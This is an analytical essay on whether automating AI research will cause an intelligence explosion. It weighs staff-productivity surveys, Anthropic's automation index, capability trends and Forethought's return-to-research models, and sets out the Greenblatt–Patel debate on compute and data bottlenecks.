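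The result depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. If coders are now 1.5 times as fast, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. If they are four times as fast, the excess is 3, which is six times as large. A sixfold difference is about 2.6 doublings, so at eight months per doubling, the higher figure puts the company about 21 months further along the same trend.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which forecasts what later systems will do. The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up progress comes mostly from inside the companies.

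### A fourfold gain or a 55% gain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the same roughly fourfold gain in productivity as the staff survey described earlier. Greenblatt's best guess was far lower, that AI helped the staff as much as working 1.55 times as fast would, or 1.75 times as fast for engineering alone. By his formula, AI progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast as without AI. If the fourfold figure meant what it appears to mean, progress would be 1.75 times as fast, and he would have shortened his median forecast for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

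Much of the gap may come from what people understand by productivity. Greenblatt separates several questions that a survey can easily mix up:

- How much faster would staff have to work, without AI, for the company to be just as well off?
- How many times more staff would it need, without AI, to be just as well off?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What share of the work did AI do?

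His conversion requires the answer to the first question. The answers to the second and third are larger. The second is larger because speeding up coders helps more than adding the same multiple of them. In the AI Futures model, for example, making coders four times as fast helps about as much as having sixteen times as many. The third is larger because people now choose work that suits AI. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt put the answer to the first question at about 1.6 for engineering, but thought the answer to the third might be from 3 to 20. An employee could therefore honestly report a fourfold gain at a company whose research had sped up by much less.

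Individual answers also vary widely. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 employees estimated gains from 30% to 700%, averaging 152%. With so few people, one very high estimate can raise the average a lot. Greenblatt would rather have a third party survey employees who understand and have thought about the different meanings.

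His own estimates are guesses too, and he has had to revise them upwards. In late 2025 he expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, but in April 2026 he estimated that it already had. That speedup was also close to the 1.8 times he had projected for March 2026 on a much faster path, which he thought Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 would require. On that path, though, engineers would have been almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September.

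The companies and forecasters also disagree about how large a productivity gain would be alarming. Anthropic watches for a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, and in April estimated that this would take about ten times the productivity gain it then observed. If that gain was fourfold, staff would have to become about 40 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives a doubling when staff are 5.3 times as productive, and he thinks the AI Futures model would give a figure of about 8. For his formula to give 40, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible. Anthropic has not published its reasoning. If Greenblatt is right, a company using Anthropic's threshold could be much closer to a doubling than it believes.

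### Claude leads a quarter of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of automation, an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends on how well Claude can judge who led a project.

A rough calculation suggests that Claude's leading 26% of the work does not greatly speed up research. If that work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work (1 divided by 0.74). By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be 1.18 times as fast and overall progress 1.12 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and the tasks Claude leads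 may be worth less than the average task.

The index could therefore rise quickly for some time before overall progress speeds up noticeably. If Claude led 90% of the work and the remaining 10% took as long as before, staff could do ten times as much, and the formula would give an overall speed-up of 2.7. As in the AI Futures model, most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work.

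### What the capability trend can detect

If AI were making AI progress much faster, new models should also improve faster. Epoch AI tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Epoch AI has estimated that the best score has grown by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

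This is good evidence that progress did not double in speed over that period, since a doubling would have added more than 30 points. It can't show whether AI made progress 10 or 20% faster. Going from 15 points a year to 18 would add only about three points over the period, and a single unusually strong or weak model could hide a change that small or make it look as if one had happened. A doubling that began in the summer of 2026 would also have added only about four points by September.

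Whether progress seems to have sped up also depends on which models are compared. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Claude Mythos Preview as a large jump in capability, and Mythos did rise above the earlier trend for Anthropic's own models. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam placed Mythos on Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Anthropic had caught up, going from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, while the best models across all companies had not improved faster than before. Greenblatt doubts that Naam's comparison is meaningful. The trend across companies is the better guide to whether AI is speeding up the whole field, although it would miss a speed-up at one company that was still behind the others.

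Even a clear speedup in benchmark progress wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Progress had already sped up in 2024, when AI still wrote little of the companies' code. The AI Futures forecasters suggest that this happened because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, and that progress may slow again once such training uses most of their compute. In that case, AI could be contributing even if the trend stayed steady, because progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic likewise argues that public benchmarks can't be used to determine how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside the companies.

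Anthropic looks for such evidence when it releases a model. It uses its own version of Epoch AI's index to check whether its models are improving faster, then investigates the cause of any change. For Mythos, it interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI of the time. It gave external reviewers more detail but kept the advance secret, so the public has to take most of this on trust. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, again reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

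This finding is compatible with the rapid rise in the automation index. Greenblatt's formula predicts an overall gain well below a doubling when Claude leads a quarter of the work, and the AI Futures model predicts that a one-time gain will partly fade. Also, the research behind a model released in September took place months earlier, when Claude led much less of it. As Zvi points out about the Mythos assessment, such a check measures only past progress, and any help a new model gives to research will show up only in later models.

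## Whether these bottlenecks rule out a fast takeoff

One argument for a slow takeoff is that research is held back by how hard experiments are to implement and how much compute they need. Thousands of skilled people have worked on both problems for years and made gradual gains. On this view, AI progress should therefore stay gradual even after AI can do research as well as people.

The same premises can support nearly the opposite conclusion. If these are the main obstacles, and AI can write the code and find ways to use less compute, then automating that work removes the obstacles. Progress on them was slow in the past because people had to do the work, and companies can hire only so many people who do it well. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would overcome them if it worked many times faster and in thousands of copies.

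This reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that takeoff would be fast. The speed depends on what research is short of. If a laboratory has forty good ideas and enough programmers for four, AI can supply the missing labour. If its experiments waste compute, AI can find savings, though each is usually harder to find than the last. If it has too few chips, AI researchers can only make better use of them, because more chips require factories and electricity. Sceptics about fast takeoff therefore have a better case if they cite chips, waiting or judgement than if they cite the difficulty of coding experiments.

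Removing an obstacle may also bring only a one-time gain. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need only a tenth of the compute it did before, total compute falls to 55% of the original amount. Further improvements to the same process can never reduce the total below 50%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the temporary acceleration from such improvements a growth spurt. They think growth spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than others. They also give the example of faster kernel code, which cannot exceed the chip's peak rate. Much of the compute-efficiency work that AI does best has a similar limit. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come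 sooner.

### When each advance speeds up the next

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an example to show when this happens. In the example, AI does all AI research and runs on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. After the next doubling, they can run four. But each doubling takes more papers than the last, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The table follows two versions of the example through four doublings.

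| AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If it takes only 1.5 times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take no more than eight months, by which point the formula gives infinite progress, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

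The dividing line is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Economists express this as the return to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and 1.7 in the one that speeds up. With fixed chips and no other limits:

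time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times better in ten months, and each later doubling takes even longer. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the same thirtyfold gain takes less than eleven weeks. Even the slower case is not slow by ordinary standards. Forethought compares it very roughly with the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefits from more and better chips.

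### How fixed compute lowers the return

Estimates of r come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought raised the figure for AI to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered that range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers got more compute each year, while AI researchers would have to work with a fixed supply of chips.

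The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a halving like this if labour and compute have equal weight. If r is 1.6, each doubling of software needs about 1.5 times as much research as the last. When labour and chips both double, research goes twice as fast and the next doubling takes 23% less time. When only labour doubles, research goes 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2) and the next doubling takes 9% more time. The return on labour alone is 0.8, half of r, so progress slows instead of accelerating, even though nothing has stopped research altogether.

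With a formula that caps the speed-up, the return falls further as labour grows. If ρ is −0.2 and labour and compute have equal weight today, another 1% of labour adds about 0.5% to research output now, but only about 0.2% after labour has risen 900-fold. The 0.8 in the example then drops to about 0.3. Whether fixed compute prevents an explosion therefore depends heavily on the disputed value of ρ, even though that value made little difference to the gain from automated implementation alone.

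Better software partly makes up for a fixed supply of chips because experiments need less compute, but it helps less if the best algorithms work only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. The Transformer helped in small models and helped more in large ones, which suggests that real algorithms fall between this extreme and algorithms that help equally at every scale.

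Training time is another obstacle, since an AI that takes months to train can't improve itself every week. Forethought suggests that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. The company would give up some capability to get the next model sooner, so training time would delay an intelligence explosion but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

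### Forecasts for the year after full automation

In August 2025 Forethought turned this reasoning into a forecast by simulating many combinations of assumptions.

| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

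The year begins when a company has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays the same, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. In the simulations, software progress is 2 to 32 times as fast at the start, with a median of 8. The simulations use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates further. They also assume that software could become a million to 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits, and that r falls along the way. Forethought puts little faith in its exact results and says this range involves a lot of guesswork.

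The simulations use a Cobb-Douglas formula, so limited compute never caps how much research can speed up. A sceptic who expects a low cap would therefore reject the forecast at an early step, however good its other estimates were.

The initial jump matters about as much as the feedback loop. Because software provides only half of recent progress, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. If software improved eight times as fast from the first day and never accelerated further, a year would bring eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth overall. So a company could have what most people would consider a fast takeoff without an explosion. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a similar calculation from a technical note on the Alignment Forum. Even with r at 0.7 and no growth in compute, the first year after full automation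 brings 3.5 years' worth of progress.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster progress would be if no explosion happens and compute keeps growing. Extra compute lets a company run more and better AI researchers, so its research workforce grows faster than a human one could. Each improvement they make also leads to further, smaller improvements. If r is below 1, this loop multiplies the original effect by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 5 if r is 0.8. Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. Unlike a growth spurt, this speed-up would last as long as compute kept growing at the same rate.

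All these figures are for AI that does the whole of research, so they don't apply to a company that has automated only implementation and compute-efficiency work. Such a company still has the same number of people to choose experiments and judge results, however good its software becomes. If human and AI labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, doubling AI labour raises their combined labour only 1.4-fold. That halves the return again, so the 0.8 in the earlier example becomes 0.4, well below the threshold.

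### Greenblatt and Patel on compute and human data

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt forecast a median of four to five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AI research is fully automated. He expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. He thought that five years of overall progress on fixed compute would require roughly eight years' worth of progress in algorithms. Software would then have to improve about eight times as fast as usual over the year, which is also Forethought's median estimate for the initial jump.

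Dwarkesh Patel asked whether companies could have built Claude Mythos within a year, without more chips, if they had automated research when GPT-3 was new. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and Greenblatt thought Mythos had taken a little over a thousand times as many. Better methods would have had to make up the whole difference. By his estimate, they have already made up much of it, since GPT-3's compute would now be enough to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. But companies were also getting more compute for experiments during that time, so we can't tell from this progress how much they would have discovered without it. Patel raised this problem too, noting that training models to reason succeeded only once compute had become plentiful.

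Patel's other main objection was that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't easily replace the experts who produce training data. He thinks models became good at programming largely because companies paid experts to write examples and build practice tasks, an industry now worth tens of billions of dollars. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of the economy, though the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer, because something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending.

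A better argument from Greenblatt was that practice tasks have improved since 2024 mainly because companies have learned which tasks to build and because AI now does much of the building. He guessed that without the last two doublings of human expert data, AI would be only slightly worse at AI research. He also counted better filtering of internet text as research that AI could do, since it requires computing power for experiments rather than more human writing. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are training models with different combinations of old and new methods and datasets to compare how much each has contributed to progress. The results could show how much improvements in data have helped, but not whether AI could have made those improvements without experts.

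They also disagreed about what AI would be able to do at the end of such a year. Patel doubted that practice on tasks a computer can grade would teach an AI to run a chip factory or get a law through Congress. Greenblatt expected AI to learn such jobs quickly while doing them, if its training included many unfamiliar situations. For example, he thinks AI can learn about as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, though not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years knows. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag behind, so there is a fast takeoff in AI research but not yet in the rest of the economy.

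Patel had long been sceptical, but said afterwards that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that this much progress in a year was plausible. He went further in a later essay, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, arguing that AI research is like mathematics, where AI has improved suddenly, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. He expects an automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, to do about fifty times as much each week. That is a reasonable estimate for thinking and coding, but running fifty times as many experiments would still require enough chips.

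### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether today's feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating. They define this as acceleration that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency > 1

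Software efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have tripled each year recently, which implies a return to research of 1. Capability can be measured in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. When training compute rises 2.7-fold, models gain about 6.5 points, and an equal gain in software efficiency is assumed to do the same. For research to keep accelerating, each point has to add at least 15% to research effort (1 divided by 6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so using it instead of Opus 4.7 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

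The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they reported in the survey for Mythos, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also needs more than labour, so research effort would have risen by less than staff productivity. Greenblatt estimates that AI helped staff as much as working 1.55 times as fast would, which implies a gain of less than 3% per point.

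Naam thinks the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between 9% and 15% is much smaller, but Greenblatt's estimate of staff productivity gives a gap of five to six times. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but he doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects diminishing returns to continue.

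Other reasonable inputs can reverse the result. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. Each point then has to add only about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey. With Greenblatt's lower estimate, the feedback would still be too weak. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year now, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

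The average also doesn't show whether the effect of each point has changed recently. If the last six of those 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the six would have added 26%. Nobody knows how the gain was distributed, but Cunningham and colleagues think each point now helps more than earlier ones did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said the evidence for the various bottlenecks was not overwhelming.

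Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert expects a loop with friction, in which extra agents and compute lead to more and more repeated work. He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Harder ideas and repeated work both lower the return, but they prevent an explosion only if they keep the return below the threshold.

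Evidence from Anthropic may support a fast takeoff. In its assessment of the company, quoted by Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there. METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its progress could now be twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Even if both claims are right, they don't show that the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, because a company's progress could double in speed and then stay at that speed.

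### What automating part of research can do

Even if feedback from automated implementation is too weak to sustain itself, it can bring full automation sooner. Suppose people working without AI would take four years to build AI that can do all of research. If AI makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast, this would take about three years and four months. At 1.75 times the pace, it would take about two years and three months. The time saved would be greater if the speed-up grew along the way.

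Automated implementation can also help with the work that remains. AI that builds practice environments cheaply can help train later models to choose experiments and interpret results. Models show early signs of improving at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Mythos did better than the person 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Once AI researchers are good enough to work alone, cheaper models would also let a company run more of them.

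Even the shortage of physical compute may ease over several years, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, and it can run into obstacles that no AI researcher can remove. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

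Forethought argues that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes sooner, because software will be further from its limits and r is more likely to be above 1. This is less clear if full automation comes sooner because implementation was automated. Researchers would then have made the same software improvements in less time, leaving just as few easy ones to find. They may even have needed more improvements, since companies would have had less time to add chips.

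A long period of partial automation would also make the later jump smaller. By Greenblatt's 2025 formula, making engineers ten times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of about 2.6. If full automation then raised software progress to eight times its original pace, the jump would be only about threefold. The year after full automation would bring just as much progress as it would have without the earlier partial automation, but the change would feel less sudden to people at the company because they would already have worked with very fast programmers for years.
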